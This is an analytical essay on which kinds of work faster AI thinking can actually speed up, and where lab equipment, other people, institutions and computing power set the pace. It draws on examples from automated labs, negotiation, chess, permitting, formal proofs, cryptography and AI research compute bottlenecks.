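| Stations | Random choice | Optimizer choosing one at a time | Optimizer choosing five at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 hours | 80 hours | 80 hours |
| 5 | 96 hours | 80 hours | 16 hours |
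| 120 | 4 hours | 80 hours | 16 hours |

With one station, the optimizer finishes six times as fast as random choice. With 120 stations, random choice finishes in a single round, and the optimizer that waits for each result takes 20 times as long. It still uses a sixth of the materials, which may matter more if the samples are expensive. The last column generously assumes that the optimizer learns as much from each experiment when it chooses five at a time as when it chooses one.

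Measurements of calendar time are rarer, and some show much smaller gains. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* describes a robotic system that made 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, which is 1.7 times as fast. In a protein-engineering project, automation cut the duration from 6–12 months to 6 months, including time lost to shipping. The project's researchers estimated that better planning could reduce this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. If they are right, most of the six months could be avoided, but this would take changes to logistics as well as faster thinking.

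### Breakdowns, supplies and scale

Before the loop can start, someone has to write instructions for the machines. Ginkgo's staff did this for the GPT-5 project, but language models can now do some of it. In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) found that their AI agent produced a valid protocol on the first attempt 97 percent of the time. They tested it on three simulated laboratories, which don't have physical failures such as spills and jams. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models that answered scientific questions well were not reliably competent at laboratory work.

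Laboratories described as "autonomous" still often need people. When a rack jams or a powder runs out at A-Lab, Sisson writes, the experiments stop and a graduate student gets an alert, sometimes in the middle of the night. Szymanski and colleagues report problems in an average of 3.9 percent of operations across A-Lab's stations over a year and a half. If each sample faced that risk at three stations, about 11 percent of samples would have a problem, or more than two a day at A-Lab's 2023 pace. People also refill the powders and clean the sample holders. For this reason, *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* recommends reporting how long a laboratory can run both with and without help.

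Busy equipment causes delays too. When demand for Ginkgo's laboratory was high, some incubations meant to last 20 hours took 30. That ten-hour delay cancels out the time saved by doing ten hours of planning instantly.

A result from a small automated test may also not hold in the conditions where people want to use it. GPT-5's cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per liter in 2-milliliter tubes but only 0.29 in the small wells that the robots used, probably because the wells let in less oxygen. It made the least protein in the wells of the paper's six best recipes, and Ginkgo's staff found out how good it was only by testing it by hand in tubes. Even in the tubes, each reaction was only 20 microliters, so a manufacturer would still have to show that the recipe works in a large tank. Another of the six recipes made only 6 of 12 other proteins in amounts large enough to see with a standard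 laboratory test.

### When more stations stop helping

More equipment shortens a search when the experiments don't depend on each other. A-Lab had four furnaces, each with room for eight samples. With 45 of these furnaces and enough robots to fill them, it could have baked all 353 of its recipes at once, if the full list of recipes had been available from the start.

The recipes that its second program proposes do depend on earlier results. For each new set of ingredients, the program starts 300°C below the expected temperature and goes up in steps of 100°C until the recipe works or the expected temperature is reached, which can take four bakes. If each bake takes a day and a target needs three sets of ingredients with four bakes each, the work takes 12 days. Four furnaces could test all four temperatures on the same day and finish in three days. A hundred furnaces would still need three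 days, because the program's choice of each set depends on which compounds the last set formed.

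## How far do other people and institutions set the pace of strategy?

Strategists have to wait for other people, much as chemists have to wait for reactions to finish. A negotiator needs the answer to one offer before making the next, and a government that proposes a treaty needs other governments to sign it. Even a general, who doesn't need the enemy's agreement, has to see how the enemy reacts before planning the next attack. Thinking faster on one side doesn't shorten response latency, the time another person or institution takes to answer, decide or act.

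Suppose a negotiation takes ten exchanges. In each, one side spends a day preparing an offer and the other takes two days to answer, so the whole negotiation lasts 30 days. If preparing offers took no time, it would last 20 days, a speed-up of 1.5. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person could finish sooner, or it could take as long as a person and prepare much more thoroughly:

| Who prepares the offers | Total time | Thinking time per offer | Thinking time during each wait |
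|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 30 days | 1 day | 2 days |
| A fast AI that answers as soon as it can | 20 days | 1 day | 200 days |
| A fast AI that takes a day over each offer | 30 days | 100 days | 200 days |

Even the AI that answers at once gets 200 days of thinking during each wait. But it doesn't yet know what the other side will say, so it has to prepare for many possible answers, and most of that work goes unused. Better preparation could also reduce the number of exchanges. If five were enough, the AI would finish in ten days, three times as fast as the person. It would probably still need some exchanges, because each side learns through them what the other will accept.

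Negotiators who answer quickly may also get better terms. In a 1982 model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two sides take turns proposing how to divide a gain that shrinks as time passes. A side that rejects an offer delays the deal by the time it needs to make a counteroffer. Suppose both sides are equally patient and the delays are short. If one side needs time *a* and the other needs time *b*, the first gets a share of about *b*/(*a* + *b*). For example, if the first side needs one day and the other needs two, the first gets about two-thirds. A side that can answer instantly gets nearly everything, because it can reject an offer without delaying the deal.

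Real bargainers don't always accept a small share, even when the alternative is nothing. In experiments where one person proposes how to split a sum of money and another can only accept or refuse, people often refuse offers of less than a fifth. A slow negotiator can also walk away and deal with someone else.

### Extra thinking time in chess

Chess is a good way to measure the value of extra thinking time because strong programs can judge the moves. In 2003 the psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared grandmasters' games at about three minutes per move with rapid games at less than 30 seconds per move. The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in the slow games and 6.85 in the rapid ones. Chabris and Hearst called the difference substantial. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, replied that a 36.5 percent increase could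 equally be considered small when players had less than a sixth of the time. Gobet also pointed out that counting blunders misses the small errors that often decide games between top players.

In *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws*, Regan (2018) measures the quality of all of a player's moves on the Elo scale, which chess organizations use to rate players. In Regan's preliminary results, cutting thinking time by 75 percent lowered the quality of play by about 200 points. A player with a 200-point advantage can expect to score about 76 percent against an opponent, so having four times as much time is a large advantage. But Regan also finds it plausible that a cut of 25 to 30 percent would lower quality by only about 30 points. If every halving of the time lowered it by 100 points, the loss from that cut would be 40 to 50 points, so the last minutes of thought seem to add less than the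 earlier ones.

Programs show diminishing returns over a much wider range. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, tested one program with different numbers of searches per move, where each search explores a possible line of play:

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
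| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Braun's tests also show why serial speed is worth more than the same amount of thinking in parallel. Running 16 searches at a time made the program faster, but each search began without the results of the others. With only 100 searches per move, the program lost about 235 points as a result. With 1,000, it lost about 45, which is within the margin of error. The program also searched partly in parallel in the last two rows of the table, so the gains there may be slightly too low.

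Records of how long people spend on each move can make thinking look harmful, because players spend longer on harder positions. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, examined more than 80,000 moves by professionals and found that faster moves tended to be better. But among moves that took equally long, those by players with more time left on the clock were better. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) found that extra time on the clock also helps stronger players relatively more.

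Speed may not make up for a lack of skill, however. Gobet repeats the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's remark that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. If so, the amateur would still have understood it less well than Euwe after five seconds, even thinking 180 times as fast.

Negotiators and generals have to guess at much of what matters, such as how badly the other side wants a deal, and more thinking can't fully replace the missing information. The benefit of extra thinking time therefore probably levels off sooner for them than for chess players, who can see the whole board.

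### Boyd on acting faster than an opponent

The other side's slowness delays a negotiation, but in a fight the faster side can take advantage of it. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described fighting as a repeated loop in which each side observes, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts. In the briefing *Patterns of Conflict*, Boyd argued that a side that goes through this loop faster keeps changing the situation before its opponent has finished reacting. The opponent's actions then no longer fit the situation, and it eventually becomes too confused to fight effectively.

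The benefit of faster thinking depends on how long the actions take. Suppose two armies each need 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out. If one could plan instantly, it would complete three operations in 72 hours while the other completed two. That is only a 1.5-fold advantage, though it could decide a battle. Faster thinking could help far more in a cyberattack, where carrying out a decision may take seconds.

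Boyd's critics dispute both the loop and the evidence for it. The British military analyst Jim Storr objects that armies observe and act continuously, not in turns, so there is no loop to get inside. Stephen Robinson argues in *The Blind Strategist* (2021) that Boyd relied on misleading accounts of the Second World War by German generals. Frans Osinga, who is more sympathetic to Boyd, thinks readers have put too much weight on speed, because Boyd's theory centered on orientation. If Osinga is right, an army with a mistaken picture of its enemy gains little by acting sooner.

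Confusing an opponent can also backfire when each side needs the other to understand its intentions. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers debated in secret for almost a week, and many of them moved from favoring an air strike to favoring a blockade. Few people would have wanted Kennedy to skip that debate. Later in the crisis, however, a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about twelve hours to reach Washington and be ready to read. The two governments set up a direct link the next year to get rid of the transmission delay.

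### How long institutions take to respond

Institutional delays are a similar mixture. Some of the time is a legal minimum, some is a queue, and some is deliberation that people value:

| Response | Time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| US review of a standard new drug | Target of 10 months after the regulator accepts the application | Analysis and queuing; the target isn't a legal minimum |
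| US environmental impact statement | Median of 2.2 years in 2024 (Council on Environmental Quality) | Studies, public comment, precautions against lawsuits, and pauses |
| Peer review of a scientific paper | Over 100 days | Mostly queuing |
| The EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | Mostly bargaining among governments and members of parliament |
| Open tender for an EU public contract | Usually at least 35 days for bids, and 10 more before signing | Legal minimums that give rivals time to bid and object |

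These times can shrink when the matter is urgent. The FDA authorized Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine 18 days after the company applied, though emergency authorization requires less evidence than full approval. In March 2020, Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief package eight days after senators introduced the first version. But officials can't treat every application as an emergency, because part of the speed comes from setting other work aside.

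The best data come from US environmental reviews. The most detailed kind is the environmental impact statement, for which Congress set a two-year deadline in 2023. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 of these statements. Agencies finished 118 in a year or less, while 15 took more than 13 years. The fast ones show that a statement can take less than two years, although they may have involved simpler projects. After finishing a statement, agencies had to wait at least 30 days before making a decision. The median wait was 2.8 months, so the legal minimum accounts for only about a third of it.

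Lawsuits explain part of the delay. *The Costs of Federal Permitting* (Bagley, 2026) concludes that most of the cost of the federal permitting system comes from the steps agencies and developers take to avoid losing in court. A fast AI could write a more thorough review in much less time, but opponents could use the same AI to look for mistakes in it. Changing the law may help more. *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules* (Guillén, 2026) reports that several recent laws and a Supreme Court ruling have already narrowed these reviews.

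More staff can shorten a queue, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that permitting agencies can't do their work well unless Congress funds them properly. AI reviewers might also shorten the queue. But if only the applicants have fast AI, the queue could get longer, as has happened where AI finds software flaws faster than people fix them or writes code faster than colleagues review it.

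Deliberation is harder to speed up without defeating its purpose. Sweden's parliament, for example, must approve a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. An AI could draft the amendment in seconds, but the delay exists so that voters can have a say.

### Do institutions set the pace of AI's effects?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think delays like these will make AI's effects on society gradual. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of AI methods from the development of products, the decision to adopt them, and their spread through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that the pace of adoption depends on how fast people can change their behavior.

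Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think human and organizational change will do more to set the pace. They believe today's institutions can change too. If clinical trials hold back new drugs, for example, they want researchers to ask how to make testing faster. They contrast their position with "technological determinism," the view that superintelligence will overcome such bottlenecks on its own.

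Their argument is strongest for changes that require millions of people to work differently. Someone with a narrower goal may need only a few people to agree, or none. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the 2025 essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation and the AI can keep improving even if society is slow to adopt it.

A fast actor can also look for a way around a slow institution. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) found that 91 percent of energy-related federal actions were exempt from the longer environmental reviews. A developer's AI could compare thousands of sites and designs to find one that would be exempt. But larger solar projects are more likely to face a full review, and developers can't lawfully avoid one by splitting up a large project. The search might therefore get the developer a smaller project sooner without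 speeding up the large one.

Another way to avoid waiting is to choose goals that need nobody's consent, such as proving a theorem or writing a program. Even then, other people can cause delays later. A company doesn't need its rivals' permission to launch a product, but it has to wait for customers to buy it.

If both sides of a negotiation used fast AI, the exchanges would take very little time. In the 30-day example, the two AIs might agree on terms within an hour. If people on each side then took two days to approve the terms, the deal would be done about 15 times faster, compared with 1.5 times faster when only one side speeds up. This gain depends on people trusting an AI to negotiate for them and not reopening the terms.

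Stock traders already let computers negotiate prices for them in fractions of a second. On May 6, 2010, automated selling contributed to a crash in US share prices that took only minutes. Prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds. US exchanges now usually stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day, to give people time to work out what is happening.

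## Where does faster thinking turn directly into results?

Mathematics is almost entirely thought-bound because its objects are abstract and can be studied without apparatus, and because a computer can check a finished proof by fixed rules. A mathematician trying to prove a theorem doesn't have to wait for cells to grow, a supplier to deliver or a rival to reply.

Faster thinking turns directly into results only in fields where the material is digital and answers can be checked quickly. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes thousands of AI agents analyzing existing measurements of millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. The analysis was fast because the data were already on a computer, but it produced only possible biological mechanisms, which scientists still have to test.

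### Software, drugs and chips

The economist Alexander Oettl compares three industries on this point. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides innovation into choosing a question, finding an idea, designing something and testing it. AI has so far helped most with design, and the industries differ mainly in how they test:

| | Drugs | Chips | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Choosing among about 10⁶⁰ possible molecules | Arranging billions of transistors | Writing code |
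| Effect of AI on design | Screens billions of molecules | Takes hours instead of months | Writes and revises code |
| Testing | Clinical trials lasting over ten years | Fabrication and reliability tests | Running the program |

Suppose a programmer spends an hour on a change and the tests run for a minute. Thinking a hundred times as fast makes the work 38 times as fast, and the Amdahl limit is a 61-fold speedup. Oettl points out that an AI can go through thousands of such rounds without touching the physical world. Finding out whether customers want the program takes longer. Chip production also gains less from faster thinking. If engineers spend 13 weeks laying out a chip and the factory takes 13 weeks to make it, instant layout would only halve the total time.

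Oettl's formula for research productivity doesn't capture this difference. It multiplies together one number for each of the four stages, so a hundredfold gain in design raises the total a hundredfold, however slow testing is. Amdahl's law does capture it, because it adds up the time each stage takes.

### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A program checks that every step follows from the axioms and previously checked theorems. Anyone can run the check, so readers don't have to trust whoever produced the proof.

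Translating a proof into Lean used to be the slow part. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a large group of mathematicians took from December 2020 to July 2022 to check one difficult result (Lee, 2026, *(auto)formalization, but why*). AI agents now do this kind of work in days. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) describes using them to translate a 145-page paper in about 36 hours. The two projects differed in difficulty, so their times aren't directly comparable, but both involved research-level mathematics.

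Without such a check, even a fast AI has to wait for experts to review its work. When OpenAI released its attempts at a set of research problems in February 2026, it relied on mathematicians' feedback to judge that at least five were probably correct. If a proof takes four days to find and peer review takes another 100, finding the proof instantly would cut the total only from 104 days to 100, but replacing the review with a one-day computer check would cut it to five.

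The check shows that a conclusion follows from the assumptions, but *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) warns that passing it doesn't guarantee that the formal statement "means what you think it means." If a faulty definition of "smooth flow" ruled out every flow, any claim about all smooth flows would pass. Someone still has to read the definitions and the theorem, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

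### Parallel search and serial speed

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They proved that when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid initially at rest, the fluid's speed can grow without bound in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked at once and had the proof 88 hours after the first ones started. The Lean version of the proof took another 17 hours.

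The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, and a token is roughly three-quarters of an English word. If the work was spread evenly over 10,000 agents and 88 hours, each agent wrote 31 words a second, about 12 times as fast as a person talks. For a person, 88 hours of thinking at that speed correspond to about six months of forty-hour weeks. A single agent would have needed 100 years to write all 130 billion tokens. These figures are rough, since some agents may have started late or paused while code ran.

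Mathematicians had worked on the problem for about 90 years, many of them for much longer than six months, so serial speed alone can't explain the result. The number of agents and the quality of the model also mattered. OpenAI describes the model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its strongest public model at the time.

Some of the work still had to happen in order. Nearly 100 agents first solved a similar problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI gave their solution to the Navier–Stokes agents, and later passed the best ideas from each group to the others. If the Euler work began when the first agents started, it took up more than half of the 88 hours, and faster agents would have shortened that part, while putting more agents on the final problem would not.

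Scientific American reports that two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had spent about a year on a related Euler problem with help from Anthropic's models. Comparing their year with OpenAI's 50 hours would exaggerate the effect of speed, because they used different models and solved a different version of the problem, one that included an outside force. OpenAI also started its search after hearing rumors that two Millennium problems had been solved. OpenAI says its researchers and agents didn't see the pair's work, but it can't rule out the unlikely possibility that anonymized data from the pair's use of OpenAI products helped improve its models.

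OpenAI's next results took far less computing. In October it released 372 results on open problems. They used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each, according to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all of them came from one agent given one prompt.

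This was also a parallel search, but across problems instead of within one. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9 percent of them. If the failures used as much computing as the successes, each result took about 32 hours, counting the failures. By their count, 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others.

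### After the proof

Once AI finds and checks a proof quickly, most of the remaining time goes to human work. On October 18, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how long waves can stay sharply focused. According to 杨 (2026), in the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, they had a Lean version the next day. OpenAI then asked outside experts how to release the proof, and published it on October 26.

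OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data" that experts have to turn into understanding. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how this happened with another of the October results, a proof that certain exceptions to the expected pattern of prime numbers don't exist. Over the following weeks, mathematicians posted simpler and simpler versions, one of them three pages long. Several of the mathematicians used AI to find the simplifications, so this stage is partly thought-bound too. But a person still needs time to absorb even a short proof.

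Other AIs can build on a result as soon as it passes a proof-checker. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) explains that mathematicians can split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together, confident that each piece is correct.

### Calculations in physics

Theoretical physicists also work without apparatus, but a computer can check only some of what they do. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3. One problem was to redo in four dimensions a black-hole calculation that a physicist had already done in five. The physicist took about a day, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that other specialists would have needed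 several.

These answers were easy to check because each was a number that nobody could guess. But physicists reach such a calculation only late in a project, after they have built a theory, chosen a question and turned it into something they can calculate. Chandra and colleagues give this as one reason AI agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in the field on their own. *PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics problems for AI, also points out that a correct number doesn't prove that the argument behind it is valid. Even a valid argument may describe a universe unlike ours, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

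### Two results in cryptography

Answers can come very fast when checking them takes almost no time, as a puzzle about encryption standards shows. In 2000 the US government adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to sign and protect data. The National Security Agency had supplied the "seed" numbers behind them without saying where they came from, so some people suspected a hidden weakness. People searching for the source mostly followed an agency employee's recollection of a joke phrase. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) reports that one of the company's models worked out in under half an hour that the seeds came from timestamps.

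Anyone with a theory about the seeds could test it on a computer by generating numbers and comparing them with the published ones. Each seed has 160 binary digits, so a wrong theory would have almost no chance of matching one by accident. A clock that counts whole seconds has only about 32 million possible times in a year, which a computer can try quickly. The searchers lacked the right idea, and once the model had it, it could be tested right away.

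Factoring large numbers is just as digital, but it takes a lot of machine time. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given larger number. The factoring record set in 2020 was 829 binary digits, and the calculation took the equivalent of one processor core running for about 2,700 years. PostQuantum.com reported that the record rose to 862 in September 2026 and to 896 16 days later. AI agents had adapted existing software to run on graphics processors, and the two record-setters ran it on idle machines.

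The agents shortened the programming, but the machines still had to do the arithmetic. By the usual formula for the fastest published method, 896 digits take about seven times as much computation as 829, and 1,024 digits take about 30 times as much as 896. Faster thinking reduces the computation only if it leads to a better method.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

AI has sped up finding security flaws in software far more than fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4 percent were marked as fixed, though the true share may be higher because some fixes may not have been recorded yet.

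Finding a flaw and writing a correction are digital work. OpenAI announced the same month that an automated system had found and confirmed 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and written corrections for them. But maintainers still have to decide whether a correction is safe and release it, and users have to install it. A hospital may put off an update because it can't switch off the machine that runs the software.

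The delay is more dangerous when attackers have fast AI too. Suppose defenders find a flaw and take 60 days to install a fix on users' machines. If attackers are equally likely to find the same flaw on any day, and would take 1,000 days on average, the chance that they find it in those 60 days is about 6 percent. If AI cuts their average to 50 days, the chance rises to 70 percent. Defenders could bring it down to about 10 percent by installing fixes within five days.

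Defenders have to fix every important flaw on every machine, because an attacker needs only one that still works. But defenders can search their own software for flaws before they release it, when they don't have to wait for users to install the fixes. Fast AI could therefore make new software much safer while leaving old equipment more exposed, especially if its maker no longer supports it.

### From digital results to wealth and power

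Many of these results haven't made anyone richer or more powerful. The Navier–Stokes problem carries a $1 million prize, which OpenAI doesn't intend to claim. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the computing alone cost "millions of dollars." Engineers will keep using the same equations to design aircraft, because the proof doesn't change how air flows over a wing. Anthropic told readers they didn't need to do anything about the elliptic curves.

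Other results may become useful after more thinking. Along with the local smoothing proof, OpenAI released a checked proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. Computer scientists had used this hypothesis to argue that many problems have no fast solution. 杨 notes that finding practical algorithms that exploit the result will still take a lot of work. A fast AI could do much of that work, waiting only for computing time. AI research is also digital, though its experiments need far more computing power.

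A digital result can also have quick physical effects when the machines that use it already exist. During the Second World War, British codebreakers read German naval messages, and the Admiralty used them to steer convoys away from submarines. The decoded messages helped within days because the ships were already at sea. Similarly, a company can send better software to millions of phones in hours, and a chip factory could use a better schedule on its existing machines.

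Such gains run out when the existing machines are working as well as they can. A better schedule might let a chip factory make more chips this month, but a second factory takes years to build. For the same reason, Oettl expects value to move to testing as design speeds up. If many companies can use AI to design promising drugs in a week, the designs will be cheap, and hospitals that can recruit patients for trials will be able to charge more.

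## Would computing power hold back faster AI researchers?

AI research is a good test of how far faster thinking can speed up work, because nearly all of it happens on computers. But researchers still have to run experiments, changing something about a model, training it and measuring whether it improves. An experiment can use many chips for days. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 percent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to the final training of its models.

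A company can often finish an experiment sooner by using more chips, but those chips have to come from other experiments. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and each experiment needs 1,000 of them for a week, so it can run ten experiments a week. If its researchers thought a hundred times faster, they might have a hundred times as many ideas, but they could still test only ten a week. To progress faster, they would have to make the experiments smaller, choose them better or learn more from each.

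### Two inputs and a ceiling

The substitution formula used earlier for thinking and experimenting also applies to thinking and computing, though writers on AI usually call its exponent ρ instead of θ. If ρ is negative and the two inputs have equal weight, then with computing fixed, progress can't exceed 0.5^(1/ρ) times its present speed, however much thinking is added.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 100 times as much thinking | With a million times as much | With unlimited thinking |
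|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |

The research group Epoch AI used this kind of reasoning to argue that AI couldn't accelerate its own development for long without more chips. It conceded that nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research. But a 2014 study of US manufacturing found an elasticity of 0.7 between labor and capital, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a limit of about six.

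Tom Davidson quotes and disputes this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He considers manufacturing a poor guide to AI research. In studies of manufacturing, the ratio of labor to capital typically changes about twofold, while AI could change the ratio of thinking to computing many thousandfold. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making each worker think faster. Most cover short periods, but over longer ones companies find methods that make better use of whichever input has become plentiful. Davidson expects fast AIs to find such methods in days or weeks instead of years, though the AIs would presumably need to run some experiments to check them.

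Davidson also argues that research depends on the number of experiments rather than on computing power itself. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. One objection is that only experiments close in size to the largest models count. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips for ten years, so researchers can now run fewer experiments at that scale, yet software progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against a rigid limit but weaker evidence against a looser one, because AI companies also hired many more researchers over the same period, which may have partly made up for having fewer large experiments.

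Finally, Davidson finds the limits in the table implausibly low. He doubts that unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, since they could stop failing experiments early, work with smaller models and make all their software more efficient. This judgment, which isn't based on measurement, leads him to put ρ between −0.2 and 0. He sees a 10 to 40 percent chance that AI could raise effective computing (computing multiplied by software efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

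Davidson thinks the exact value of ρ within his range makes little difference until the amount of thinking has grown about 100,000-fold, but the formula suggests it matters sooner. With a thousand times as much thinking, progress would be 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is 0.

### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity is the percentage by which computing per researcher rises when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during those years, so a company that could easily use computing in place of researchers should have bought much more computing per researcher.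 Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that computing and researchers replace each other easily.

They then repeated the calculation using the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, instead of its total research computing. The estimate fell to −0.10. This elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing unless the company could also run more large experiments.

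The results differ because the largest models grew faster than the price of computing fell. If computing becomes half as expensive while the largest training run becomes ten times as big, an experiment at the largest scale costs five times as much. Over the decade, the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. The first calculation uses the price of a unit of computing, which fell, so the growing share suggests that computing can replace something else. The second uses the cost of an experiment at the largest scale, which rose, so the same trend suggests that the companies couldn't manage without computing.

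However, the second estimate deserves little weight. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. That makes the number of large experiments the same for every company in every year, so they had no variation from which to estimate the effect of running more or fewer. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The first estimate uses the same assumption, along with staff counts that include people who do no research.

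Cunningham and colleagues, including both researchers who wrote the earlier study, now call its findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would double progress, labor and computing are strong complements.

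*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) identifies the same gap in the evidence. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't set off an intelligence explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI already contributes enough to research for progress to keep accelerating on its own. By their rough figures, a 1 percent gain in software efficiency raises the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability, by about 0.065 points. For that gain to produce another of the same size, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. They estimate that each point has raised it by around 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, so a 1 percent gain leads to a further gain of only about 0.6 percent. The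 9 percent figure appears to be rising, but a shortage of computing power for experiments would tend to lower it.

Running AI researchers also takes chips, and Tadepalli (2026) examines this use in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If the number of chips is fixed, AI that learns to do more kinds of research task has to spread the same computing over all of them. For progress to keep accelerating, AI must become more capable and also need less computing to run. In simulations covering the published range of estimates, both improved fast enough in 49 percent of cases. The computing needed to run the AI was the tighter limit in 80 percent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent isn't a probability, and deliberately leaves the computing used by experiments out of the model, so any shortage there would be an additional obstacle.

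### The dispute over Amdahl's law

The scenario *AI 2027* depends on very large speed-ups in AI research. Its forecasters estimate that people would need well over a century to develop superintelligence without help from AI or additional computing power. The forecast fits most of this work into a few years by assuming that AI coders first make research 5 times as fast, and that later systems make it 25, 250 and eventually 2,000 times as fast.

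In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman objects that such speed-ups are possible only if almost every part of the work gets faster. AI companies design and run experiments, but they also collect data, write evaluations and manage training runs, among many other things. In the discussion that followed, Newman imagined 200 such activities, each making up at least 0.1 percent of the work. If AI doesn't help with ten of them, those ten make up at least 1 percent of the work, so research can become at most 100 times as fast.

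Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the forecast's AI researchers would be at least as good as people at the ten leftover activities and would do them 30 times as fast, which would raise the limit on the overall speedup from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt is right about activities that consist of thinking. Amdahl's law limits the speedup from an AI that can do only part of the work, but if the AI can do all of the thinking, the only limits left are waits that don't depend on thinking speed. In AI research, the most important is probably the wait for computing power for experiments, which Greenblatt agrees could matter a great deal.

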